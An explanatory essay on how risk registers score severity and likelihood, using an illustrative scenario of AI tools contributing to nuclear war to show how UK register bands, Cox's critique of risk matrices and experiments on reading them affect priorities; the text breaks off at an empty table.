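# Severity and Likelihood in Rating Catastrophic AI Misuse: What a 5 for Severity and a 2 for Likelihood Means for Priorities

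## What the severity and likelihood scores mean

A risk register is a list of scenarios that could do serious harm. Each entry usually has scores, an owner and planned measures. Governments keep registers for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, and companies keep them for fires, lawsuits and failed suppliers. People use the list to compare dangers that have little in common and decide which get money and attention first.

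Many registers give each scenario two scores. Severity is how much harm the scenario would do if it happened, and likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period. Both scores commonly run from 1 to 5. A risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, assigns each pair of scores a priority. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum, a partnership of emergency services, councils and health providers in one English county, publishes a typical matrix. Its *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) places risks on a grid of 25 cells, and the colour of each cell shows whether the risk is low, moderate, severe or critical.

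Researchers have applied the same procedure to catastrophic misuse of AI. Misuse here means harm that comes from human decisions about how to use AI. It includes deliberate attacks and reckless deployment, such as giving an unreliable system a job in which its errors can kill people.

The running example is a "nuclear warning scenario" in which, within five years, an AI tool used in, or against, a nuclear-armed state's warning or command system contributes to a nuclear attack that kills over one million people. The target is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on nuclear use. Suppose that an organisation rates the scenario 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood in its register. (This rating is illustrative and doesn't come from a published register.) Most readers will take the scores to mean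 "terrible but unlikely", but they need the definitions of the scores to know how terrible and how unlikely.

### What a 2 for likelihood stands for

The UK government publishes the definitions behind its risk register, so the register is a good place to see how a level gets its meaning. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the government departments that own the risks also score them, and outside experts then challenge the scores. The companion volume, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives the likelihood bands, which are the ranges of probabilities that each likelihood level covers. The table sets these bands beside the death tolls that the UK government's *National Risk Register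 2025* (2025) gives as examples for each severity level. The two scales are independent, and their levels share a row only because they have the same number.

| Level | Likelihood band | The same band in chances out of 500 | Severity: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | fewer than 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 to 5 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 5 to 25 | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 25 to 125 | 201–1,000 |
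| 5 | over 25% | more than 125 | over 1,000 |

Each likelihood band is five times higher than the one below it. On this scale, a 2 for the nuclear warning scenario would mean a chance of between one in 500 and one in 100.

The levels form an ordinal scale, that is, a scale whose numbers give an order but not the distance between levels. A risk at level 4 is more likely than a risk at level 2, but it is not twice as likely: level 4 starts at 5% and level 2 at 0.2%, a ratio of 25. (Anyone who multiplies the 5 by the 2 and ranks the scenario by the answer, 10, is doing arithmetic on labels.)

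Other organisations can choose different bands. The UK government starts its top level at 25% because every risk in its assessment is fairly unlikely, and a scale with equal steps would put nearly all of them in one column. A company that divided the range from 0 to 100% into five equal parts would use a 2 for anything between 20% and 40%, a probability at least twenty times as high as a British 2. In the nuclear warning scenario, the company's 2 would mean roughly a one-in-three chance of a million deaths in the next five years, and an organisation that believed this would drop most of its other work.

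Verbal labels don't make the likelihood scores clearer, because different documents use different words for the same percentages. The UK government's 2026 guide labels the 5–25% band "High", while its 2025 edition matches that band to the standard vocabulary of the government's intelligence analysts, in which 5–25% is "highly unlikely". That vocabulary calls everything under 5% a "remote chance", so levels 1, 2 and 3 all get the same phrase. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum calls 0.2–1% "low". The percentages are consistent across these documents, which is a fair argument for writing them down.

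The period matters almost as much as the band. Likelihood in the UK scheme is the chance of the scenario "occurring at least once in the assessment timescale", in the words of the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*. For accidents and natural hazards the timescale is five years. For malicious risks it is two, because, as the UK government explains, malicious threats can change much more quickly. If the yearly chance stays constant and each year is independent of the last, a probability $p$ over $T$ years becomes

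$$1-(1-p)^{n/T}$$

over $n$ years. Put the two-year band for level 2 through this formula and it comes out at roughly 0.5% to 2.5% over five years, which straddles levels 2 and 3 on the five-year scale. So two risks can both sit in column 2 of the British matrix while one of them is about two and a half times as likely per year as the other. Over fifty years, a five-year 2 grows to between 2% and nearly 10%.

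The nuclear warning scenario fits both sides of this divide, because it could involve an AI tool failing inside a warning system, which looks like an accident, or someone using one as a weapon against the system. A British assessor would have to decide which time period applied or split the entry in two. The running example avoids this problem by using five years for both.

UK assessors score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk once they have set aside highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood score applies only to that version. If the threshold for the nuclear warning scenario were ten thousand deaths instead of a million, more possible events would qualify and the probability could only go up. The meaning of "contributes" is just as important. If it covers any war in which an AI tool processed some of the warning data, the probability approaches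 that of nuclear war as a whole as militaries adopt such tools. If it covers only wars that would not have happened without the tool, the probability is smaller and much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

According to the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, a reliable analysis needs a realistic and in principle complete description of the ways the present can lead to the outcome (*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2024). Few register entries come close to this. But even a partial description lets two assessors find out whether they disagree about the same event or have pictured different ones.

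A usable version of the 2 would therefore read something like "We estimate a 0.2% to 1% chance that, at least once in the next five years, a nuclear attack that would not have occurred without the AI tool kills over one million people." A bare 2 is harder to dispute because one colleague may take it to mean 1 in 500 and another 1 in 3, without either noticing the difference. The UK government also gives each score a confidence rating, which it draws as lines extending from the dot on the risk's own chart. For a probability this hard to estimate, the lines may be more informative than the dot.

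### What a 5 for severity stands for

Deaths are only one part of the British severity score, which the government calls "impact". Assessors score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one number. They consider harm to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. On the economic scale, a 5 means damage in the tens of billions of pounds.

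A 5 can describe quite different events. In 2026 the top row of the British matrix contains both a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill and a loss of drinking water. The UK government moved the water risk up to that row after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than it had expected, although the water supply itself had not become more dangerous.

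More importantly for catastrophic AI misuse, the top level has no upper limit and includes every event with at least 1,001 deaths. The thresholds below it rise about fivefold at each step, from 8 to 40 to 200 to 1,000. If that pattern continued, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, a catastrophe with a million deaths would be in level 9, and one with a billion would be in level 13. On the published scale, they all score 5. The nuclear warning scenario involves at least one million deaths, about a thousand times the minimum for the top level, but it would get the same severity score with 1,001.

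To see what this does to a comparison, it helps to have a quantity that does keep track of size. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible sizes:

$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is one possible size of the loss and $p_i$ is the probability of a loss of that size. Take a scenario that kills exactly one million people and has a likelihood somewhere in the British band for level 2. Its expected loss is between 2,000 deaths (0.2% of a million) and 10,000 deaths (1% of a million) over the period. For a scenario that kills a billion people, the same band gives between 2 million and 10 million. Both scenarios are a 5 and a 2, and they occupy the same cell of the matrix.

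The sum over sizes also matters, because "over one million" covers outcomes of very different sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that the nuclear warning scenario has a 0.5% chance of happening, and that if it does, there is a 90% chance that it kills 2 million people and a 10% chance that it grows into a war that kills 100 million. The smaller war then has a probability of 0.45% and contributes 9,000 expected deaths, while the larger one has a probability of 0.05% and contributes 50,000. The larger war accounts for about 85% of the expected loss even though it is nine times less likely, so an assessor who pictures the typical case when choosing a severity score will overlook most of the expected loss.

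The British practice of setting aside highly unlikely extremes has a similar effect, because it removes the most extreme outcomes before anyone scores them. This is defensible for the government's purpose, which is to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. If a few thousand casualties would already overwhelm hospitals, planners may gain little from a finer scale at the top. But the scale causes problems when people use it to rank catastrophes against each other.

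Other institutions distinguish among catastrophes that would all score 5. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and separately defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. A nuclear attack that killed one million people in a single region of Britain might well meet neither definition, but it would still score 5 for severity in the British scheme.

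### Nuclear war and AI in the UK register

The UK government scores mainly the effects on the UK, even for events that happen abroad. The published entry closest to the nuclear warning scenario is the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, in which one state falsely believes that an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike, leading to a limited nuclear war between two countries. The expected effects include catastrophic casualties in the region, famine from fallout and from the effect on the climate, and higher food prices and migration in Britain. On the matrix this war scores 4 for impact, in the same row as heatwaves and river flooding. The score measures mainly the harm that the war would do within the UK, across the seven kinds listed above, so it does not imply that the government thinks a nuclear war is about as bad as a flood.

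The 2025 matrix placed the likelihood of this entry at level 4 (5–25%), and the 2026 matrix places it at level 3 (1–5%). This drop is hard to interpret because it could reflect a change from just over 5% to just under 5%, or from nearly 25% to 1%. It is also unclear whether the percentage covers two years or five, because a nuclear launch in error is both a deliberate act and a mistake, and the entry has no label showing how the government classes it.

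The six entries in the catastrophic row of the 2026 matrix are a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack, two radiation accidents, a national power outage, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic. None is about AI or nuclear war. In the 2025 edition, the cell for impact 5 and likelihood 2 was empty. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2023 edition put the likelihood of the radiation accidents below 0.2% and that of the large attack and the power outage at 1–5%. The government listed no change to those scores in 2025.

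An empty cell is weak evidence that no risk belongs there, though, because the government doesn't publish some of its most sensitive scenarios. A note in the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK but gives no scores for it.

AI is missing from the matrix for a different reason. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way of life, and it assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The matrix covers acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. However, the department that owns an acute risk must now give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI interact with it and make it worse. The nuclear warning scenario would therefore probably never get its own entry, but would be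 a reason to raise the likelihood or severity of an existing nuclear one. This avoids counting the same war twice, but it also means that nobody would see a separate number for AI's contribution, which is what an organisation concerned with AI misuse most needs to know.

### A published attempt to score AI misuse

Scores for AI misuse itself are available only outside government. Martin rates disaster scenarios on two ten-point scales in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. The report is hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the long-run dangers of advanced AI. "Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, and Martin uses "misuse" in the broad sense adopted here, to mean harm that stems from human decisions.

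Two of the scenarios involve nuclear weapons. "Catalytic Conflict" resembles the nuclear warning scenario. Russia's automated AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise near the Russian border and mistakes the exercise for the launch of a drone swarm. NATO panics and, without time to check, strikes first. Russia's conventional forces fall back, it turns to tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides eventually fire their full arsenals. Martin gives this scenario 5/10 for plausibility and 7/10 for severity. In "The 60 Second War", the United States and China fight over Taiwan and the lead in AI, using drone swarms, engineered pathogens and new kinds of nuclear weapons. Nobody can call the forces back because decisions have been delegated to AI. Martin gives this scenario 4/10 for plausibility and 9/10 for severity.

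Both wars would score 5 on a scale that tops out at 1,001 deaths. Martin can separate them because his severity score measures the chance that the scenario causes an existential catastrophe, in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. A 10 means certainty. His scale can therefore distinguish between disasters above the British scale's maximum, but it makes everything short of existential catastrophe look mild. A scenario that killed fifty million people and left civilisation able to recover ought to score close to 1.

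Martin's own numbers probably don't follow the definition. Read literally, the 7/10 for "Catalytic Conflict" means a 70% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Yet Martin says in the same report that nuclear war by itself probably does not threaten extinction through nuclear winter, and cites human resilience and shelters that could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild. This doesn't flatly contradict the score, because an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. Still, the 7 seems more like a judgment that this war would be very bad, though less bad than the other one, than a probability.

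The plausibility scores are even further from probabilities. They are conditional on a baseline world some ten to twenty years ahead, in which AI has developed gradually, mostly does what its operators want and has spread through nearly every kind of work. To get an unconditional likelihood, one would have to multiply by the chance that such a world arrives. Martin also cautions that one scenario, which he rates 7/10, is not more than 50% likely just because it resembles present trends. So a 5/10 does not mean a 50% chance, and the report has no table of bands to show what chance it does mean. Someone with consistent beliefs could give both the 5/10 for "Catalytic Conflict" and the 2 out of 5 in the running example, even though the dangers are much the same, because the two scores differ in period, condition and unit.

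Martin writes that the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement", and they are meant to pick out scenarios that deserve more research. The underlying evidence is also weak. The report starts from the 2019 survey of AI researchers, in which respondents' median confidence in their own probability estimates was 2 out of 7.

For a scenario rated 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, his advice about lopsided scores is more useful than the scores themselves. He puts scenarios that rate high on both scales first, but keeps the others on the list for two reasons. A likely scenario with low severity can make other disasters more probable or more severe. He rates "Misaligned Metrics", in which firms rush unreliable AI systems into everyday use, 7/10 for plausibility and 2/10 for severity, and counts it as a possible risk factor for worse things. A severe scenario with low likelihood could be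 a "black swan", an event that catches people off guard because they had not prepared for it. The nuclear warning scenario, at 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, belongs in this second group. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the scenario on the list, but it doesn't help decide how much preparation is justified, since it would apply equally at a likelihood of 1% and at one in a million.

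## How the two scores are combined, and what goes wrong

There are three common ways to combine the two scores for each scenario in a register into one order of priority, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an engineering example of each. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how a product can break, engineers multiply a severity rank by the ranks for other factors. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, they add the ranks for severity, exposure to the hazard and controllability, and the total determines how demanding the safety requirements are. Under MIL-STD-882C, an American military standard, they look up the pair of scores in a table that assigns a priority to each combination.

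The rule for combining the scores can decide which danger gets attention first. Scenario A, the nuclear warning scenario, scores 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood. Scenario B, a smaller and more probable disaster, scores 3 and 4. Multiplying gives 10 for A and 12 for B, so B comes first. Adding gives 7 for both. A coloured table could put either scenario first or tie them, because somebody has to colour the cells by judgement before placing any risk in them (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). With only three or four colours for 25 cells, A and B may well get the same one.

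Even the direction of the numbering can change which scenario comes first. Some organisations use 1 for the worst level instead of the mildest. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a review of the oil and gas industry by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who found this numbering in five of the 30 papers they examined. If we renumber the levels this way, A scores 1 for severity and 4 for likelihood, B scores 3 and 2, and the products are 4 and 6. A low product now means a high priority, so A comes first, even though we have learned nothing new about either scenario.

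### What the levels imply about expected loss

The rules above use only the labels, but comparing the scenarios' expected losses requires the probabilities and death tolls that the labels stand for. Suppose that each likelihood level is five times as probable as the one below it, as in the UK bands, and that each severity level is ten times as deadly as the one below it, with one million deaths at level 5 and therefore 10,000 at level 3. The geometric mean of each likelihood band's endpoints gives a probability of about 0.45% for level 2 and 11% for level 4. A's expected loss is 0.45% of a million, or about 4,500 deaths, and B's is 11% of 10,000, or about 1,100. A's expected loss is therefore about four times B's, although multiplying the scores ranked A second.

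The same calculation works for any pair of levels. Let $l$ be the likelihood level and $s$ the severity level, let $a$ be the factor between one likelihood level and the next, and let $b$ be the factor between severity levels. The expected loss $E$ is then

$$E = p_0\,a^{l} \times L_0\,b^{s}$$

where $p_0$ and $L_0$ are constants that fix where the two scales start. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

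$$\log E = \log(p_0 L_0) + l\log a + s\log b$$

The logarithm of the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of the two levels, where each weight is the logarithm of that scale's step size. In the example, the base-10 weights are 0.7 for likelihood and 1 for severity. The weighted sum is 6.4 for A and 5.8 for B, and this gap of 0.6 means that A's expected loss is about four times B's.

A is two severity levels above B and two likelihood levels below it, so the ratio of A's expected loss to B's is $(b/a)^2$, where each severity level multiplies deaths by $b$ and each likelihood level multiplies probability by $a$. A is the larger risk if the severity steps are bigger than the likelihood steps, and the risks tie if the steps are equal. If we swap the steps, so that likelihood goes up by tens and severity by fives, B becomes the larger risk. With A still at a 0.45% chance of a million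 deaths, B is a 45% chance of 40,000 deaths, which is an expected loss of about 18,000, compared with 4,500 for A.

| Way of comparing | A (severity 5, likelihood 2) | B (severity 3, likelihood 4) | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 10 | 12 | B |
| Add the scores | 7 | 7 | tie |
| Multiply, with 1 as the worst level | 4 | 6 | A |
| Expected deaths, likelihood steps of 5 and severity steps of 10 | 4,500 | 1,100 | A |
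| Expected deaths, likelihood steps of 10 and severity steps of 5 | 4,500 | 18,000 | B |

Somebody who sees only the scores therefore can't work out which scenario is the larger risk, however carefully they combine them.

By the same formula, adding the scores gives the correct order for the middles of the bands if both scales have the same step size. Krisper describes the three ISO 26262 scales as logarithmic, so adding them is at least the right kind of operation. Multiplying would be right if each level were proportional to the thing it measures, so that a 4 for likelihood meant twice the probability of a 2. If each level is instead a fixed multiple of the one below, no choice of step sizes makes multiplication reliable. For example, a scenario that scores 3 on both scales has a product of 9, so it ranks above a scenario with severity 5 and likelihood 1 and above one with severity 1 and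 likelihood 5, which both have a product of 5. Ranking it above the severity-5 scenario is correct only if the likelihood steps are bigger, and ranking it above the likelihood-5 scenario is correct only if the severity steps are bigger.

All of this assumes that every level has an upper limit, but the UK's top severity level has none. The UK death tolls otherwise rise about as fast as the likelihoods, so A and B could have similar expected deaths, but they could also differ more than 400-fold with the same total score. A 3 for severity means 41 to 200 deaths, and an 11% chance of a death toll in the middle of that range gives about 10 expected deaths. A 0.45% chance of a million deaths gives 4,500.

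The spread within a single cell is even greater. The cell for 5 and 2 includes both a 0.2% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of a billion, whose expected losses differ 5,000-fold. The same problem arises outside nuclear war. JPT gives the example of an oil-industry matrix whose top category begins at $20 million, so it would rate a loss of that size the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

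People who use risk matrices usually intend them to rank risks by expected loss. According to JPT, risk in this setting means consequence multiplied by probability. A defender of matrices might argue that priorities don't have to follow expected loss, and there are serious arguments for using other standards for catastrophes.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of risk matrices, found that even a well-designed coloured grid can only roughly match the numbers underneath. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, goes through the proof. Severity and probability each run from 0 to 1, and the risk at any point on the grid is their product. A designer divides the grid into cells and colours them green for the lowest priority, red for the highest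 and yellow for anything between.

Cox places three conditions on the colours. The mildest, "weak consistency", is that every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell. It doesn't restrict yellow cells. "Betweenness" means that if severity and probability both rise gradually, a risk can't go from green to red without passing through another colour. "Consistent colouring" means that equal risks should get equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, because the curves that connect points of equal risk slope downwards while the borders of the cells are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applies it only to red and green. A cell is red if its risks are comparable to those in other red cells and none is as low as a risk in a green cell, and the rule for green is the reverse.

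These conditions limit which cells can be red. First, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If it did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of the shared edge would slope downwards and pass through both cells, so some points in the green cell would lie above it and some points in the red cell would lie below it. Those green points would have higher risks than those red points, which would break weak consistency. Second, no cell in the bottom row or the left-hand column can be red. The cells there extend to zero probability or zero severity, so each contains risks smaller than some in the green corner.

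If betweenness and consistent colouring are also required, the whole bottom row and left-hand column have to be green, and the row and column next to them can't contain any red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible pattern, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible pattern, with four red cells in that corner.

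The nuclear warning scenario has a likelihood of 2, which puts it in the second row from the bottom, so a matrix that meets all of Cox's conditions can never colour it red, even at the maximum severity. This is because his axes have equal steps. On such an axis with five levels, the middle of level 5 is less than twice the middle of level 3, whereas in the comparison of A and B it is a hundred times as high. If each level is instead a fixed multiple of the one below, the lowest cells need not reach down to zero, and the argument for keeping red out of the edges no longer works. A designer could then colour the cell for 5 and 2 red and still satisfy weak consistency. Red still cannot touch green, because lines of equal risk still slope downwards. An organisation that copies a "consistent" colour scheme from a matrix with equal steps onto one with steps of five or ten may therefore rule out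 a high priority for the scenarios it worries about most.

Cox's most quoted result is that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously compare" fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The remaining comparisons include ambiguous ones as well as wrong ones. The three-by-three pattern helps to explain the figure. Only a red risk and a green risk are certain to be in the right order. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, the chance of drawing one of each is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{5}{9}$, or about 12%. For all other pairs, the colours are either the same, so the user has to guess, or different in a way that may or may not reflect the real order. The four-by-four pattern does better, at about 22%. Most matrices in use aren't built to these rules, though. JPT reports that most of the papers in the oil-industry review had inconsistently coloured matrices, and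 that some had red cells with lower risks than some of their yellow ones.

Cox calls giving very different risks the same rating "range compression". The 5,000-fold spread within the cell for severity 5 and likelihood 2 is an extreme case. Using numbers instead of colours doesn't fix the problem, which affects any scoring method that sorts quantities into ranges, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). Writing "10" beside A in a register loses the same information as marking it with a yellow square.

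Range compression also distorts decisions about what to do. Suppose that a new procedure cuts the probability of A from 0.9% to 0.3%. For a million deaths, that lowers the expected loss by 6,000, but A stays at level 2 and its position on the matrix doesn't change. Another measure cuts the probability of B from 5.5% to 4.5%. With 10,000 deaths at stake this lowers the expected loss by only 100, yet B drops from level 4 to level 3 and the matrix registers an improvement. Cox concludes that an organisation can't allocate resources effectively on the basis of the matrix's categories. (What each measure costs matters too.)

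### Why severe but unlikely risks fare worst

Cox's harshest criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severity and frequency are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less frequent. In such cases, he argues, its users could make better decisions by choosing at random.

Vatanpour and colleagues restate the example behind this. A matrix has two levels on each axis, low and high, divided at 0.5. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and the mixed cells are medium. Every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and its risk is severity times frequency. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is rated "medium", and its risk is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated "low", but its risk is higher, at 0.14. The same reversal happens with any such pair, because every medium hazard has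 a risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has a risk above it (apart from ties at the borders). Using the matrix to pick the greater risk from a medium and a low hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

A and B are related in the same way, since the more severe one is less likely. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many of the settings where people use matrices, partly because successful safety work makes the worst accidents rare. The pattern is plausible for a register of AI misuse too, since small frauds happen all the time and nobody has yet seen a nuclear attack caused by an AI tool. Such a register has few entries where both scores are high or both are low, which is where a matrix is most reliable.

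How often the reversal happens in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. The infections ranged from HIV, which was very severe but occurred in about one in a million donors, to the Epstein-Barr virus, which was much less severe but occurred in nine in ten. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. The matrix compressed the range of risks, with those in the "low" category differing by a factor of 1,000, but it still put the medium risks above the low ones. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards, generated from a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these were rated medium even though their risks were lower than that of a real virus rated low. The matrix had logarithmic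 scales on both axes, which may partly explain why the real data produced no reversal. The severity figures were also the researchers' own judgements. The study therefore supports Cox's logic, but it is weak evidence that real registers often do worse than chance.

Reversals can also occur when the numbers are known. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two machines, one that leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another that leaks ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small leak counts as negligible in severity and is rated a medium risk, while the larger one is rated high. Over a week, the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the larger leak. The order is reversed because severity is rated per leak and both frequencies fall into the same category.

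Krisper lists 24 problems, which span the whole procedure from choosing the factors to making the decision. Many arise because the scales are ordinal. He remarks that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying them seems reasonable once they have numbers attached. Other problems concern the people who give the scores. For instance, assessors tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would push a scenario that deserves a 5 for severity towards a 4. Small differences in borderline cases can also have large effects. In the car standard, a slightly lower exposure score can move a component down one safety class and halve the development effort. Krisper acknowledges that some of the problems also affect quantitative methods. For example, no method can detect a cause that everybody forgot to include.

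Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reached a similar conclusion in their oil-industry review. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers, found 527 that mentioned risk matrices, and narrowed them down to 30 that recommended matrices and gave a worked example. When they changed the boundaries of the categories, the ranking of the risks usually changed too, and no accepted rule specifies where the boundaries should go. They could not measure how far each matrix distorted the distances between risks because none of the 30 papers contained enough numbers. They also could not find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

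### How people read a matrix

Mathematical objections would matter less if readers corrected for them, for example by remembering that each level is several times the one below. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers do this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. They ran two randomised online experiments with members of the British public, using the UK register's likelihood bands and asking about hypothetical floods.

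In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two floods was more likely, and then 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks, for example by deciding which flood's likelihood had been reduced more. Most people could read the standard matrix, averaging 6.8 out of eight on the basic questions, but they averaged only 7.6 out of 18 on the comparisons. Readers of the text scored 7.2 on the comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant. The logarithmic matrix did beat the text, with 7.75, but the gain was small.

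The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the format, where the explanation of the levels appeared, and the labels on the axes. Half the participants saw the usual labels from 1 to 5, and the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times the one below. People with the usual labels again averaged 7.6 out of 18, while those with the new labels averaged 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the new labels made easy.

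The new labels also repair the multiplication rule. If each likelihood label is five times the one before it and each severity label is ten times the one before it (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000), A scores 5 times 10,000, or 50,000, and B scores 125 times 100, or 12,500. A's score is four times B's, which is the correct ratio. An organisation that insists on multiplying its scores could fix much of the problem by changing the numbers on the axes.

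Even with the better labels, people got about two-fifths of the comparisons wrong. The experiments were also limited. Each matrix contained only one or two risks, whereas a real register may contain dozens, and most participants had never used a matrix before. Participants who had used one did comparatively well with the standard version. But experience with numbers does not guarantee that people will read a logarithmic scale correctly. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic ones.

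Colour seems to introduce a separate bias. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group behind the experiments, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. This preference was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work. It would favour cutting B from 5.5% to 4.5% over cutting A from 0.9% to 0.3% if B's step crossed a colour boundary. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the purpose is to inform rather than persuade. The full study (Proto and colleagues, 2023), quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, adds that the colours may be arbitrary when no numerical cut-offs separate the categories.

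### The case for keeping the matrix

Matrices remain popular, and Talbot (2017) defends them in *What's right with risk matrices?* He says that they keep a workshop on track, prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself, and let a group sort many risks quickly and fairly consistently. He isn't a neutral party, because he has helped build risk-register software that includes a matrix tool. He accepts that Cox's criticisms are true but argues that most of them apply only when an organisation uses the matrix on its own, without clear definitions of the risks and levels or any separate look at costs and benefits.

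The claim about discussion is plausible, but the experiments don't test it because their participants worked alone. If one person gives the nuclear warning scenario a 2 and another gives it a 4, the team has learned something important. But the benefit comes from having to define the scenario and defend a score, not from multiplying the scores afterwards. A team could have the same argument about a percentage.

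Talbot defends speed by saying that a matrix only has to identify the risks that need attention, so it hardly matters whether one of them comes third or fourth. This is fair when the errors are small and the list is long enough, but not near a cut-off. If an organisation reviews everything that scores 12 or more, it reviews B but not A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. Talbot's sample matrix adds the scores, and he writes that multiplying them would set the same priorities in practice. But adding leaves A and B tied, while multiplying ranks B higher.

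His best reply to Cox is that no tool can reliably compare more than a small share of randomly chosen hazards. For a danger like the nuclear warning scenario, there is a lot of truth in this. If its probability could be anything from 0.05% to 2%, the expected loss for a million deaths lies between 500 and 20,000, and B's 1,100 falls inside that range. No method could rank the two with confidence. But a calculation with ranges makes the overlap visible, whereas the scores 10 and 12 suggest a definite order. Krisper recommends calculations of this kind in place of matrices. Assessors estimate a plausible range for each input, a computer simulates many combinations, and the result is a curve showing how probable it is that losses will exceed any given amount. (His group is developing a tool for this, so he has a stake in the outcome as well.)

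Logarithmic axes come closest to answering Cox because they deal with some of the mathematical problems. They let one grid hold both common accidents and rare catastrophes. If the steps on both axes are equal, adding the scores puts the middles of the cells in the right order. If the steps are unequal, a weighted sum does. Logarithmic axes also remove the need to keep a severe, unlikely risk out of the red. However, they don't remove range compression. If each likelihood step is a factor of five and each severity step a factor of ten, the largest risk in a closed cell is 50 times the smallest, so the order of two cells is certain only if their middles differ by more than a factor of 50. A and B differ by a factor of four, so their order is uncertain. Logarithmic axes also don't help with a top severity level that has no upper limit.

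Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices but use them "to inform, but not drive" decisions. That seems right for most everyday risks, since a quick sort takes little effort and mistakes are easy to correct. Saving time this way is harder to justify for the few scenarios in the top severity level. An assessor who gives A a 2 for likelihood and B a 4 has already chosen a probability band for each. With a million deaths for A and 10,000 for B, those bands give 2,000 to 10,000 expected deaths for A and 500 to 2,500 for B. Writing both ranges in the register takes a minute and shows that A is probably the larger risk, although B could be.

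## The different nuclear scenarios behind one rating

A range of probabilities is only useful if all readers have the same event in mind, and "AI causes a nuclear catastrophe" could refer to several. In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which military AI could make nuclear war more likely. A government could let AI decide on launches or targets. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. It could fail while running something nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid. It could corrupt the information that reaches leaders, help attackers break into command systems, or upset the balance between rival arsenals. Because the chapter is about military AI, it leaves out terrorists who want a bomb and attacks on nuclear power stations, though a risk register could list either under the same heading.

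The table sorts these dangers into five scenarios. Only the top two clearly fit the nuclear warning scenario, in which someone uses an AI tool in or against the warning or command system of a nuclear-armed state.

| Scenario | Misuse or accident? | Main barriers | Part of the nuclear warning scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
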